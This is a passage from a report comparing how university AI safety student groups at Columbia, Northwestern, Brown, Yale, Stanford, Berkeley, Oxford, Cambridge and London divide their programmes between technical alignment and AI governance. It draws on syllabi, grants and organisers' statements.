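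The table compares the topics that the three groups announced for early 2026. Columbia's entries come from the four questions it uses to advertise the fellowship, so its readings may cover more topics.

| Topic | Columbia | Northwestern | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress | Yes | | |
| Risks from misuse and misalignment | Yes | | |
| Audits and evaluations | Yes | | Yes |
| Computing hardware | Yes | | Yes |
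| American regulation | | Yes | Yes |
| EU and Chinese regulation | | Yes | Yes |
| Who holds power in AI governance | | Yes | |
| AI in warfare | | Yes | |
| AI-assisted coups | | Yes | |
| Copyright | | Yes | |
| Middle East and North Africa | | | Yes |

Columbia and Northwestern have no topic in common, but two of their topics are related. An AI-assisted coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without needing many soldiers and officials to cooperate, is an extreme case of misuse. Columbia's questions start from what AI systems can do and how someone might check or limit them. Northwestern's topics start from politics, and a student who follows the news would recognise most of them. Brown's spring course falls between the two.

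Copyright stands out among Northwestern's topics because it has little to do with severe harm, though it is a live dispute between AI companies and the people whose work they train on. Warfare and coups do involve severe harm, and it is surprising that neither Columbia nor Brown lists them. Columbia has a closer equivalent to Brown's session on the Middle East and North Africa than the table suggests, because Barkett's national strategies included those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

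These differences probably come from the facilitators. Barkett said that Columbia's sections followed their leaders' strengths, and Brown reserved a session for one person's choice of subject. This has advantages, since students will work harder for someone who knows and likes the material. But two people who have finished an AI policy fellowship may have studied almost none of the same material, and a group's syllabus can change completely when a facilitator graduates.

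Brown's decision to drop the machine learning session is riskier. The founder at George Washington regretted how little his members knew about the technology, and Brown's policy fellows still read about compute governance, where the difference between training and running a model matters. The foundations session might cover it, but that session would also have to cover everything else a newcomer needs.

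Brown students can also get policy practice through faculty. CNTR, a research centre at Brown, has had students track AI bills and score them with a framework for judging how mature the legislation is. Brown CS Blog's *Brown University Students Track And Score AI Bills* (2026) quotes one of the students, Emily Hong, who wrote that legislators across the United States had introduced over 1,000 AI-related bills since January 2023. The computer scientist Serena Booth started a summer school in technology and policy, hoping to train researchers to work in government or do technical research informed by policy, according to Brown's Data Science Institute (2025). Georgia Tech's computing faculty mostly strengthened the technical side of the student group there, while computer scientists at Brown have also worked on policy, though outside the student group.

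### What a separate club gains and loses

The main argument for a separate policy club is that it can reach students who would never join a technical one. Simpson's account of the Yale club fits this, and 40 fellows is a good number for one term. But she described who the club was for, and nobody has published what its fellows study. There is also no evidence that Yale's alignment club put policy students off, since the policy club existed first.

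Columbia's experience casts doubt on whether a separate club is necessary. Its policy fellows have come from public policy, law and political science as well as technical subjects, even though they had to apply to a group called the AI Alignment Club. Harvard's oversubscribed policy fellowship is also part of a safety group. A separate application with no machine learning requirement seems to remove much of any deterrent effect a technical group has. Some students may still have seen the word "alignment" and never applied, and a group's figures would not include them. Northwestern's name is an easy precaution against this.

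The case for a separate policy club is stronger after the introductory fellowship. At Columbia the next organised course is technical, so a policy fellow has to fit into a research group or find something elsewhere. Yale's policy club was piloting its own policy research groups in autumn 2025 and hoped to extend them beyond the university. Its organisers don't also have to run a technical programme. This inference rests on two campuses, and Yale's research groups were too new to judge, but Georgia Tech had the same imbalance as Columbia.

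The drawback is that the club can drift away from catastrophic risk. Columbia's policy fellowship aims to introduce students to the risks from advanced AI, and its members attend the same socials and talks as people who research those risks. The stated aims of Yale's policy club include no such commitment. That is reasonable for a club about ethics and governance, and its members may well discuss extinction anyway. But for someone who wants more people working on severe risks, the 40 Turing fellows are not equivalent to 40 policy fellows at Columbia. The George Washington group had the same difficulty while working inside a foreign policy club.

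Separate clubs also have to arrange contact that happens naturally within a single group. Simpson told the newspaper that her club was beginning to explore a project with the Association, Yale's club for technical projects, that would combine her club's policy knowledge with the Association's technical skills, and hoped to finish it that semester or the next. She did not name the club for long-term risk as a partner. If the cooperation goes no further, Yale's policy students will meet people who build AI systems but not necessarily people who study how such systems fail.

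The evidence on running separate clubs is mixed. The Association had shrunk to about five members before its relaunch because, according to its co-president Ananya Krishna, its leadership was not effective enough and its communication and funding had fallen through. The policy club kept going during this time, which it might not have done as a track within the Association. But each club needs its own leaders, and a group as short of teachers as Northwestern's would struggle to staff two. Northwestern's organisers said in both fellowship notices that a lack of experienced facilitators kept them from accepting more people.

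A separate club therefore makes more sense at Yale, where the professional schools had already created an audience for AI policy, than at a university where the same four or five people would run both clubs. Yale's two clubs could also make up for much of what they lose by being separate, since students can join both and the clubs could recommend each other's fellowships, as MIT's group does with Harvard's.

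## Stanford and Berkeley

Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley are both in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to OpenAI, Anthropic and several nonprofits that research AI safety. Their students can meet alignment researchers nearby but live a long flight from Congress. Both universities also train some students for policy work. A safety group on either campus might therefore neglect governance because local researchers draw its members into technical research, or because the university already teaches policy. The two groups have published few figures, so it is harder to test these explanations than it was to examine the retention gap at Georgia Tech.

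### What the groups offered

The table lists the programmes of Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) and the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). A blank cell means the record is missing for that term, and the group may well have run a programme then.

| | Technical programmes | Governance programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2022–23 | Alignment discussion groups, which 100 students completed; a student-led seminar for credit | A reading group in the plan; unclear whether it met |
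| Stanford, since 2023 | | |
| Berkeley, 2022–23 | A student-led course; the first round of the mentorship programme SPAR | |
| Berkeley, 2024–25 | Five research projects in the autumn | |
| Berkeley, 2025–26 | | A policy fellowship in the autumn; a policy hackathon from January to March |

SAIA's plan for its first year covered both technical AI safety and governance. In *The Tree of Life*, Gabriel Mukobi used "alignment" to include governance, and proposed recruiting from policy clubs as well as AI clubs. Newcomers would say which subject they preferred. They would join a technical reading group by default, but students who thought governance suited them better, such as those in public policy, would follow a governance curriculum.

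Some people thought the field needed a few exceptional recruits rather than many good ones. Mukobi replied that this might be true of research scientists at the time, but not of governance, security or operations. His reply supports recruiting most widely in the subjects his plan treated as exceptions. He may have kept the technical default because he took much of the plan from the organisers at Harvard and Georgia Tech, whose groups taught alignment.

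In June 2023 Mukobi added a note that the year had been quite successful but had diverged significantly from the plan. Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported the next month that 100 students had completed the group's introductory and intermediate discussions of alignment. It does not mention a governance programme, but it was about the fear of human extinction, so its reporter had little reason to look for one. There is very little evidence after that. An undated profile of Stanford AI Alignment gives its mission as careers, community and research, which could include policy.

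The Berkeley AI Safety Student Initiative (BASIS) is better documented. A profile, also undated, describes students interested in robust, interpretable and safe machine learning, with a student-led course and a research programme. BASIS's *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) presents the five research projects of autumn 2024 as a taste of machine learning safety research. The organisers screened applications and sent each one to at most two mentors, who made the final choice. Most projects took at least eight to ten hours a week, four or five times the weekly meeting time of an introductory fellowship.

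BASIS turned to governance later, drafting a syllabus for a policy fellowship in autumn 2025. It took most of the syllabus from Harvard's group, AISST, including the four main items for the first full week: a video on neural networks, a paper on AI and national security, and two short pieces on the speed of progress. The Berkeley organisers added an opening meeting on how AI safety differs from AI security, which deals with deliberate attacks. Although Berkeley is near some of the world's leading AI laboratories, the organisers assumed that policy students would need an introduction to neural networks. The group has not published the number of applicants or places with the syllabus.

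Borrowing a curriculum made the fellowship easier to start, because BASIS needed facilitators but not a law professor or anyone who could write an AI policy course from scratch.

The group's next governance programme, the US AI Policy Hackathon, was open to students across the country. BASIS released three prompts on 23 January 2026 and gave entrants until 1 February to submit a policy brief on one of them. The subjects were deepfakes in elections, the local effects of data centres, and export controls. Finalists came to Berkeley at the end of February. Nine days is short, but entrants had co-working sessions and, unlike George Washington's writing fellows, a set question and a fixed deadline. BASIS has not reported how many people registered or submitted a brief.

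Only the prompt on export controls is closely related to the severe risks covered in the fellowship's second week. Deepfakes and data centres are easier subjects for students who have never read about AI safety, so an organiser who wants entries from many universities has good reason to choose them.

Good Ventures, the foundation whose grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists a $227,000 grant to BASIS for its work in AI safety education, research and policy. The grant is undated, so it is unclear whether the money came before or after the policy programmes.

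### Stanford's summer placements

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the university's ethics centre jointly run Stanford's main policy scheme for students. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Names 12 Tech Ethics & Policy Fellows* (2023), the first class had 12 graduate students, and the ethics centre chose 14 students for an undergraduate track. The graduate students studied responsible technology and policy in the spring, then worked full time over the summer for federal agencies, think tanks and legislative offices in Washington.

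Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) describes the second class, also of 12 graduates, who spent ten weeks in their posts. HAI required applicants to have completed technical coursework, reasoning that fewer than 1% of new AI doctoral graduates enter public service, so people who understand the technology are often missing when officials make policy. The founder at George Washington cited the same shortage but recruited policy students, whereas HAI recruits technical students and teaches them about policymaking in Washington.

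One fellow, Allison Jia, who studied biomechanical engineering and computer science, joined the staff of a Senate committee that was finishing a bill on how the federal government buys and uses AI. Her team consulted more than 100 interested parties. When she objected to a definition in the bill, she researched it and explained her reasons, and she says the staff made the changes she thought necessary. Another fellow worked on benefits for people in financial crisis, and a third gave talks on AI literacy at the American Enterprise Institute.

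By 2025 the choice of hosts had widened. Stanford's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships* notice for that year's graduates offered paid summers at technology companies and civil society organisations as well as in federal agencies and Congress. Stanford's *2026 Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships* offered undergraduates the same. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Tech Ethics & Policy Summer Fellowships* says that coterms, who take a bachelor's and a master's degree together, could apply to both tracks.

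It is unclear whether the graduate track still exists. Stanford HAI's *Student Opportunities* advertises a fully funded summer for graduates in Washington and California. But its *Tech Ethics & Policy Fellowships* describes placements "in past years", gives advice on finding a summer post, and refers undergraduates to a 2027 round.

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but not undergraduates, can also join a research team during the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Policy Working Group* asks for about ten hours a week, pays a stipend and requires no policy experience. Its members work with law and computer science faculty on questions such as how governments should evaluate the AI tools they use. Some of this work is close to technical governance, and past projects include an index that rates how transparent AI developers are about their models.

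There is no sign that members of SAIA took part in these schemes, though the evidence is weak. HAI published biographies of ten of the 12 graduates in the 2023 class and profiles of three fellows from 2024, and none mentions the group. But the biographies are only a paragraph long, and in March 2023 SAIA was still in its first academic year. Six of the ten 2023 fellows were in computer science or electrical engineering, fields where a technical safety group also tries to recruit.

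### Berkeley's AI Policy Hub

Berkeley's program was smaller and dealt more directly with severe risks. Its Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and CITRIS, a University of California technology research institute, started the AI Policy Hub in 2022. Fellows were Berkeley graduate students from various disciplines who researched AI governance. CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub* begins with the potentially catastrophic risks of AI and reports 18 fellows in three cohorts, with 11 faculty advisers. The Future of Life Institute, whose co-founder Max Tegmark advises the MIT group, funded the hub. The institute's *University of California at Berkeley* lists a recommended grant of $600,000, or about $33,000 per fellow if the grant paid for all three cohorts and nothing else.

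Undergraduates could not join the Hub. A graduate member of BASIS could have applied, but CITRIS's account does not name the fellows, so it does not show whether any of them belonged to BASIS.

Policy students also had opportunities through CITRIS. In autumn 2025 it invited students from its four campuses to apply for government internships in spring 2026, and that October it helped run Berkeley's first Tech Policy Week.

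### Do nearby laboratories pull groups towards research?

The best evidence for this explanation is that BASIS's earliest known programmes were all technical. SPAR started at Berkeley in 2023 with supervisors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and Berkeley's alignment centre, among others, although several came from European universities. Faculty also support technical work. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) describes a reading group run that spring by a statistician, a philosopher and a doctoral student, in which students could earn credit for a group project.

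Most groups were technical in 2022, including those at Georgia Tech, Virginia and Northwestern, which have no leading AI company nearby. Nine groups, including Stanford's, had run the standard alignment course that spring. Berkeley's had not, although it probably had more alignment researchers within walking distance than any of the nine. Groups therefore did not need researchers nearby to run a technical programme, and having them nearby did not lead to an early one at Berkeley.

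Nearby researchers may matter more after the introductory course, when members want to do their own research. Even then, the number of projects differed little. BASIS planned five for autumn 2024, and Georgia Tech's group ran six the following summer by recruiting professors who did not work on safety. Berkeley students probably benefited from supervisors who knew the field, which could affect the quality of the projects more than their number.

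Mukobi thought professors mattered, and told the Anchorage Daily News that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley, where younger faculty worked on alignment. But the newspaper also quotes his plan to avoid seeking out AI professors who did not share the group's concerns, because he feared for its reputation. SAIA's early technical programme therefore drew little on Stanford's computer scientists and relied on a curriculum that anyone could download, as groups far from California did.

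AI companies are visible at Stanford. The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026) reported that a course on frontier AI had filled its 500 places and had a waiting list, and that the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to speak. Students who take the course may well want jobs in industry, but nobody has shown that they then joined SAIA, or that its organisers chose their programmes with such students in mind.

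On this evidence, being near the laboratories helped Berkeley's group run research projects, but there is little reason to think it kept either group from teaching governance. BASIS was still close to the laboratories when it started its policy fellowship, in the same term as Georgia Tech's.

### Did the universities leave less to do?

The two campuses seem at first to fit the idea that university policy training replaces student programmes. Stanford offered undergraduates and graduates summers in Washington, and its student group has no confirmed governance programme. Berkeley's Hub took only 18 graduates, and its student group opened a policy fellowship.

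The placements cannot explain why the Stanford group first chose technical reading, because Mukobi made it the default in 2022 and HAI did not name its first fellows until March 2023. If the group did not add governance later, the placements might explain why.

Stanford undergraduates could read about AI regulation in ordinary courses, which are a closer substitute for a club's policy reading group than a summer job is. In winter 2025 Stanford offered a course on AI governance that students could take for credit or audit with permission. That autumn it offered another, with the political scientist Rob Reich and a doctoral student who had helped lead the drafting of the EU's first code of practice for general-purpose AI.

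But Stanford also taught technical safety. In autumn 2025 it ran a lecture course on reward functions, human preferences and the validation of AI systems. Another course, *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence*, had guest lectures from alignment researchers, and SERI, the university's existential risk initiative, lists an introductory course that combines alignment, ethics and governance. If university teaching displaced student programmes, these courses should have reduced SAIA's technical work too, without tilting the group towards either subject.

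Other campuses provide stronger evidence against the idea that university teaching replaces student governance programmes. Professional schools at Harvard and Yale teach AI policy, yet Harvard's student policy fellowship is oversubscribed and Yale's policy club is older than its alignment club. University teaching seems to create an audience for these programmes at least as often as it replaces them.

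The numbers also weaken the explanation. The Hub averaged six fellows a year, all of them graduates, while Georgia Tech's first policy fellowship received 94 applications in one term. However well the Hub trained its fellows, it would have left almost all the demand for an introductory course unmet. If it admitted one cohort a year from its launch, its three cohorts had probably finished by summer 2025, a few months before BASIS's policy fellowship began. That timing is consistent with BASIS filling a gap, but most of the gap had been there from the beginning because the Hub never admitted undergraduates.

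## Oxford and Cambridge

Yale's students have separate clubs for AI policy and alignment, whereas the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) covers both governance and technical work. OAISI formed in the summer of 2024, when the safety and governance team of OxAI, the university's general AI society, left to become its own group. It committed to supporting both kinds of work and running programmes in each. Judging by the programmes it has run since, it has spent far more time on technical work.

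### Why the team left

Oxford had a student safety group before OAISI. Its organisers founded it in January 2022 to get more and better technical people into AI safety research, according to *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*. They launched it inside an AI society rather than an effective altruism group, and found that this reached a much larger technical audience. Between 24 and 73 people came to each of nine speaker events, and 65 signed up for the standard alignment course. Only 57% of them had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so about 28 came from other subjects and might have preferred governance.

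The organisers later withdrew their endorsement of parts of the post, including its purely technical objective. It is unclear whether their group became OxAI's safety and governance team, which had governance in its name by 2024.

In *About Us*, the OAISI team gives two reasons for leaving OxAI. They thought Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organisation devoted to supporting research and education in the subject, and that many capable people at Oxford had not yet come across the field or were not working on it. An OAISI page with earlier wording added that undergraduates in particular would benefit. The team mentions no quarrel with OxAI or disagreement about governance.

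The rest of the explanation has to be inferred from circumstances. OxAI has officers for entrepreneurship, sponsorship and careers, and its stated mission is that anyone should be able to learn about AI. Safety was one of OxAI's many interests, whereas OAISI concentrates on catastrophic risks. Independence also made it easier for OAISI to raise money and hire. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £23,575 for OAISI's access to a shared office, according to Good Ventures. In June 2025, the group advertised for its first employee. These benefits came after the split, so they may not have been the motive.

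The team gave up the general society's audience, which the 2022 organisers had found very useful. After the split, OxAI's entry on the Oxford students' union website still included a Safety and Governance Lead, so the society also remained involved in the subject, at least nominally.

### Three weeks together, then two tracks

OAISI's first fellowship, the *Strategy Fellowship* of autumn 2024, put off the choice between technical work and governance by covering questions that matter to both in six weekly two-hour meetings. Fellows first discussed how soon very capable AI might arrive, including the scaling hypothesis (the idea that systems keep improving as developers train them with more computing power and data) and "biological anchors" (a method of estimating how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with brains). They then discussed what the AI companies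 are trying to build, how an AI system might take control, who makes the chips, the rivalry between the United States and China, and whether anyone could slow development down.

The organisers hoped to attract both beginners who wanted to compare the approaches and people already working on technical safety or governance, who would see how their work depended on these questions. A syllabus like this suits undecided newcomers, but it does not prepare participants to train models or draft rules.

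For early 2025, OAISI provisionally replaced it with a six-week course. All fellows spent the first three weeks on the strategic questions, then joined either a technical or a governance cohort for three weeks to study the most promising ways to reduce the risks. Each cohort had five to eight people, who did the reading during the two-hour meeting.

The organisers paid facilitators by the hour and let them teach one half of the course or both. This makes a two-track course easier to staff, because a doctoral student in machine learning can lead three technical weeks without explaining export controls. A group that runs parallel tracks from the first week needs facilitators who can teach the general case for worrying about AI as well as their own subject.

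Fellows had to be accepted a second time to continue into the specialist half, and the organisers placed them according to their background as well as their interests. The second selection let Oxford's organisers turn away people who cared about AI but not safety, whereas the organisers at Harvard and MIT had relied on the early weeks of their 2022 course to put such people off. A drawback for governance was that a law student who joined for the policy half could be turned away before reaching it. OAISI has published no figures for applications, places in each track or the number who continued, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened.

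The design leaves little time for either subject. A governance fellow at Oxford had six hours of specialist meetings, compared with 16 in Harvard's policy fellowship and about two in MIT's mixed course. Oxford's shared weeks probably covered some of what Harvard counts as policy, so the comparison slightly understates Oxford's governance teaching.

### The bootcamp

OAISI's most intensive programme is the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford (ARBOx), which runs full-time for two weeks. The first ran from 6 to 17 January 2025 and used a shortened version of ARENA, the practical machine learning course that MIT's group also teaches. Participants built a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, then studied interpretability and replicated one or two research papers. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) credits CaMLAB, a similar programme in Cambridge, as the inspiration for the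 syllabus. OAISI provided meals and accommodation, and helped with travel.

In a footnote to the first announcement, the group particularly encouraged strong applicants who intended to work in governance, saying that some understanding of machine learning is useful in many jobs. However, ARBOx expects familiarity with linear algebra and Python, so the footnote helps programmers who are considering governance more than policy students who need to learn how a model works.

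The second bootcamp, in summer 2025, was aimed at postgraduates and professionals, though strong undergraduates could apply. About half of it covered interpretability, according to a reply under OAISI's *Apply to ARBOx2* (2025). James Lester, an economics student who became OAISI's president, worked on admissions and evaluation for the second and third rounds. Participants rated their agreement that the programme had developed their technical skills at an average of 9.15 out of 10. Of the 19 who answered a question about its length, 14 were happy with two weeks and five wanted longer. Lester thought much of the value came from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction. He also warned that end-of-course feedback can mislead, and said the group was following up with participants after six months.

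For the fourth round, in June and July 2026, OAISI (2026) planned a second stream for "generalists" that required no technical background. The proposed topics included communicating the risks of AI, judging projects and grant applications, forecasting, and starting new organisations. Participants would have spent their afternoons on writing sprints, simulations and a project of their own.

This stream would have widened the bootcamp, but it was not a governance stream. Nothing on the provisional syllabus focused on law, regulation or government, though a policy student might have found the forecasting and writing useful. The organisers wrote that careers outside research were probably underrated, but OAISI later edited the announcement to say that it would not run the stream, leaving only the technical research stream. It gave no reason, but had said from the start that the decision depended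 on the number and fit of applicants. It reported many more qualified applicants than places for the technical research stream.

### Where the organisers' time went

OAISI also holds regular meetings for people who have finished an introduction or are already doing research. The technical roundtable met every Monday evening, and researchers shared new developments in technical safety over dinner. The *Governance Roundtable* met on alternate Tuesdays for members who wanted to learn more about AI policy, and it seems to have been closer to a reading group than a place for researchers to exchange work. Both required an application.

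| Programme | When | Subject | Time for each participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy Fellowship | Autumn 2024 | Shared strategic questions | 12 hours |
| AI Safety Fellowship | Early 2025 | Shared, then technical or governance | 12 hours, 6 of them in a track |
| ARBOx | Four rounds, January 2025 to July 2026 | Technical | Two weeks, full time |
| Technical roundtable | Running in spring and summer 2025 | Technical | One evening a week |
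| Control reading group | Spring 2025 | Technical | Not stated |
| Project evenings | Spring 2025 | Any AI safety project | Up to four hours a week |
| Governance roundtable | Undated | Governance | One meeting every two weeks |

The project evenings were open to any AI safety project, but took place in the computer science department. OAISI listed no governance programme among its current activities in spring 2025, and that summer it listed only the technical roundtable as running. The governance roundtable may have started afterwards.

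The imbalance toward technical work is largest in hours. If the second ARBOx had only the 19 participants who answered the survey question, and each worked seven hours a day for ten days, that round provided 1,330 hours of technical training. At six hours each, OAISI would have needed more than 220 people in its governance track to match it, or at least 28 full cohorts. Any full-time bootcamp will involve far more hours than an evening course, but the group chose to run a technical bootcamp four times and has not run a governance one.

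Some of these hours went to people from outside Oxford, because ARBOx accepts and houses applicants from elsewhere. A good part of OAISI's technical work therefore serves the wider field, so the hours are a poor measure of what Oxford students want to study. They still reflect fairly well how the organisers spent their time.

The interests of the group's leaders do not explain the imbalance. The president in 2024–25 studied philosophy, politics and economics and was interested in how controls on computing power could prevent misuse, according to OAISI's *Current members*. Lester, his successor, has done research on market failures in AI governance and invited students from policy or less technical backgrounds to contact him. Three of the five committee members in 2024–25 were studying computer science, two of them together with philosophy.

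The supply of teaching material is a more likely cause. ARENA gave OAISI a ready-made syllabus with exercises that either run or fail, and Cambridge had already shown how to shorten it. Nobody had produced anything comparable for governance. A two-week governance course would need people to write it and experts to comment on participants' work. Technical training also has clear next steps. OAISI names former participants who went on to MATS, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and a group that wants to show results has good reason to repeat a programme like that.

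Students in Oxford could do policy research through Oxford GAP, a programme separate from the student group. It put people into teams of two to five for short research projects that took five to ten hours a week, and one of its project leaders came from GovAI. Policy fellows at Columbia and Georgia Tech lack this kind of step after the introductory course.

### Oxford's AI Governance Initiative

Oxford also has a large research centre in the field, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI). Its directors are Robert Trager, a social scientist who specialises in international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning. AIGI's *About* describes it as one of the few centres that study AI governance from both technical and policy perspectives, which makes it a good nearby model for a student group that wants to combine the two.

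Most of the centre's new money for students goes to technical governance. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £4,251,555 over four years to set up a programme in the subject, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025). The sum is about 180 times Open Philanthropy's grant for OAISI's office. The programme supports doctoral students in engineering and computer science, as well as postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. AIGI (2025) planned to take four to eight doctoral students a year, and seven joined that autumn.

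AIGI's researchers have studied verification mechanisms built into chips, how cloud providers can tell what kind of work a customer is running, and how much access to a model an outside evaluator needs. This work requires engineers, and the programme looks for applicants with a background in engineering, computer science, statistics or mathematics. A politics student from OAISI's governance track would have little chance of a place without retraining.

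The programme seems permanent enough to affect future students. In September 2026 the University of Oxford was advertising a three-year contract for an officer to work on it (*Programme Officer*, 2026).

The grant and the doctoral programme probably did not influence the student group's early decisions. OAISI left OxAI about nine months before the grant, and it had chosen its two tracks before AIGI launched the programme in March 2025. But AIGI was already active in 2024, when it held more than 20 coworking sessions and an evening for nearly 100 technical governance researchers (AIGI, 2024), so some of OAISI's organisers could easily have met its staff.

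OAISI's later programmes are better evidence of whether the centre shaped its work. If it had, OAISI would probably have taught some technical governance, such as how to audit a model or verify what a data centre is doing. That subject would also have suited a group that wanted to serve technical and policy students together. But ARBOx teaches interpretability and reinforcement learning, and the reading group was on control. None of the three newsletters that AIGI issued between December 2024 and November 2025 mentions OAISI.

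AIGI and OAISI have some links, mainly on the technical side. In October 2025 Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at AIGI, taught a week-long course in the engineering department, and one of his three teaching assistants, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, sat on OAISI's committee. The lectures were open to all Oxford students, but the practical sessions were only for a doctoral training programme. The first three days covered the alignment problem, training methods and evaluation, and interpretability. The fourth covered governance, economic effects and security, and included a policy exercise (Barez 2025, *AI Safety and Alignment*). More people attended than the centre had expected.

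The two organisations also worked on the Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford on 14 May 2026, AIGI as a partner and OAISI by supplying volunteers. Two of the eight talks on the agenda were on governance, one about regulating the most advanced AI systems and the other about cooperation between China and the West. AIGI also ran a panel on developments in the United States, China and the EU (Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026)).

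The centre has therefore given Oxford students more to attend, but there is no sign that it changed what OAISI teaches. Its funded places are for postgraduates and researchers, so it leaves out undergraduates, as Berkeley's AI Policy Hub did. OAISI is well placed to help them, and its governance track was a start, but a six-hour course is little preparation for a doctoral programme that expects engineers.

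### Cambridge's two descriptions of itself

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is less of a student club than OAISI. It brings together students, full-time researchers and professionals. It is part of Meridian, an organisation with a city-centre office for more than 100 people working on AI safety, biosecurity and related problems.

In *Mission*, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's organisers write that they "focus on technical research: getting more people to do it, and doing it ourselves", but in its entry on the Cambridge students' union website, the Hub says it focuses on both technical research and policy work. Neither text is dated.

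The mission statement is probably the older text, and the Hub may have added policy since. In it, the organisers wrote that some projections gave humanity "mere decades or less" before AI transformed the world. In early 2025 they told applicants to their introductory course that this might happen within years, and opinion in the field moved the same way over time. Alternatively, the organisers may mention policy in the students' union entry because it has to appeal to undergraduates in every subject, even if they spend little time on policy.

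The Cambridge AI Safety Hub's hiring suggests that it still put technical work first in 2025. That July, *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025) advertised for a Technical AI Safety Programme Manager, who would help to run research programmes and design workshops, "both technical and non-technical alike". The advertisement said a background in computer science, machine learning or mathematics would help but did not mention law or politics, so the person in charge of any policy workshops was likely to be a technical specialist.

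The Hub probably had material for teaching policy, since the governance curriculum that the Georgia Tech organiser recommended in 2022 came from Cambridge, but it may not have had people who wanted to teach the subject.

### The Fast Track and the mentorship programme

The Hub's introductory course balanced policy and technical research more evenly than its mission statement did. CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* ran for six weeks in February and March 2025. Participants first attended one to three workshops on the main ideas of AI safety, with assignments. Those who did well enough could go on to more specialised workshops and lectures, and had to attend at least four of these to finish.

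Participants could specialise in a technical track or a governance and policy track, both open to people with no background in AI. The organisers listed five sample questions. Two were technical (how to reverse engineer a neural network, and whether mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour could make AI safer). A third was whether sanctions on the chip industry speed up the race between major powers. The other two, on when AI might surpass people and how to prepare for AI that does research, would also have suited Oxford's Strategy Fellowship.

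The Cambridge course and OAISI's early 2025 fellowship ran at almost the same time, and both began with shared material and selected people again before they specialised. Oxford fellows then stayed in one specialist cohort for three weeks, while Cambridge participants chose workshops from a common list. A politics student at Cambridge could therefore attend a session on interpretability without leaving the policy track, if the session did not require programming. The Cambridge course required three to five hours a week, or 18 to 30 hours in total, compared with 12 at Oxford.

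The organisers expected nearly everyone to live in Cambridge or London, and offered to cover train fares for Londoners who could not otherwise come. They invited civil servants and public policy students, among others. This gave the policy track access to government employees, whom few student groups can reach. The organisers do not report how many came, or how participants divided between the tracks.

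After the course, the Hub's main programme for students is MARS, which matches them with experienced AI safety researchers. OAISI recommends MARS to its members as a way to begin a research portfolio. The Hub made MARS part of the technical manager's job, which suggests most of the projects are technical. The Hub also holds regular discussions of papers with guests from Google DeepMind and the university.

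### ERA and technical governance

Policy students in Cambridge can also compete for a place on the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which pays early-career researchers to work on a project with a mentor. ERA, the separate organisation that runs it, partners with AIGI in Oxford and with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. ERA describes technical governance as its distinctive focus and held a forum on the subject in August 2025. Former fellows now work at organisations including RAND and the UK AI Security Institute.

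The next round lasts ten weeks, from January to March 2027, and has separate tracks for AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety (Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (2026)). Most student groups cover technical AI governance in only one session of a course on another subject.

Even with three tracks, the boundaries are hard to draw. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025) lists a project called "Safety Frameworks for Future AI Firms" under technical safety. The fellow is a Harvard doctoral student in applied physics who is also interested in how countries could verify agreements on AI. Judging by its title, the project could have gone under governance. ERA may have sorted fellows by academic training rather than by project topic.

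ERA had some influence on the Oxford group through Lester. He studied economics at Cambridge, where he heard about the risks of AI through the effective altruism community. As an ERA fellow in 2024, he researched whether safety measures might achieve less than expected because they encourage companies to deploy AI more recklessly. Later that year he was on OAISI's committee and helped run its introductory programmes.

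A beginner is unlikely to follow the same route straight from a student course. ERA recruits well beyond Cambridge, and its 2025 technical fellows included doctoral students. An undergraduate who had just finished the policy half of the Fast Track would therefore be competing with people several years ahead.

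## London, Brussels and other cities in Britain and Europe

Both student groups in Washington started with AI policy and had officials and analysts in the same city. London and Brussels are the closest European equivalents. London has Whitehall, the centre of British government, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In Brussels, the European Union's institutions negotiated the EU AI Act, which puts stricter duties on AI systems that pose more risk. Being near government does not seem to be enough to produce student governance groups, since students in Nottingham, Groningen and Tilburg have done more than those in London or Brussels. Brussels has no documented student safety group, and London's one governance society does not include severe risks among its aims.

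### Four societies in London

The London School of Economics (LSE) is a social science university about a mile from Whitehall. Its Artificial Intelligence Law & Governance Society aims to bring together students, academics, policymakers and people from industry. Its events cover regulation, the ethics and social effects of AI, and whether governments need new laws and sanctions. It runs workshops on how lawyers use AI, and encourages members to enter essay competitions or build models with data science students. At two events in March, probably in 2025, it hosted an LSE scholar who works on American and Chinese technology and a policy manager from Google DeepMind.

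A member of the society could learn a good deal about AI regulation and never hear the argument that AI might escape human control. The society pays as much attention to legal careers as to the rules themselves. Much like the AI policy caucus at Harvard's Kennedy School, it covers governance without being a safety group. LSE's staff could have supplied speakers on government. In February 2024, experts from its law and public policy schools discussed the EU AI Act and British policy at LSE Law School's *Regulating AI* event.

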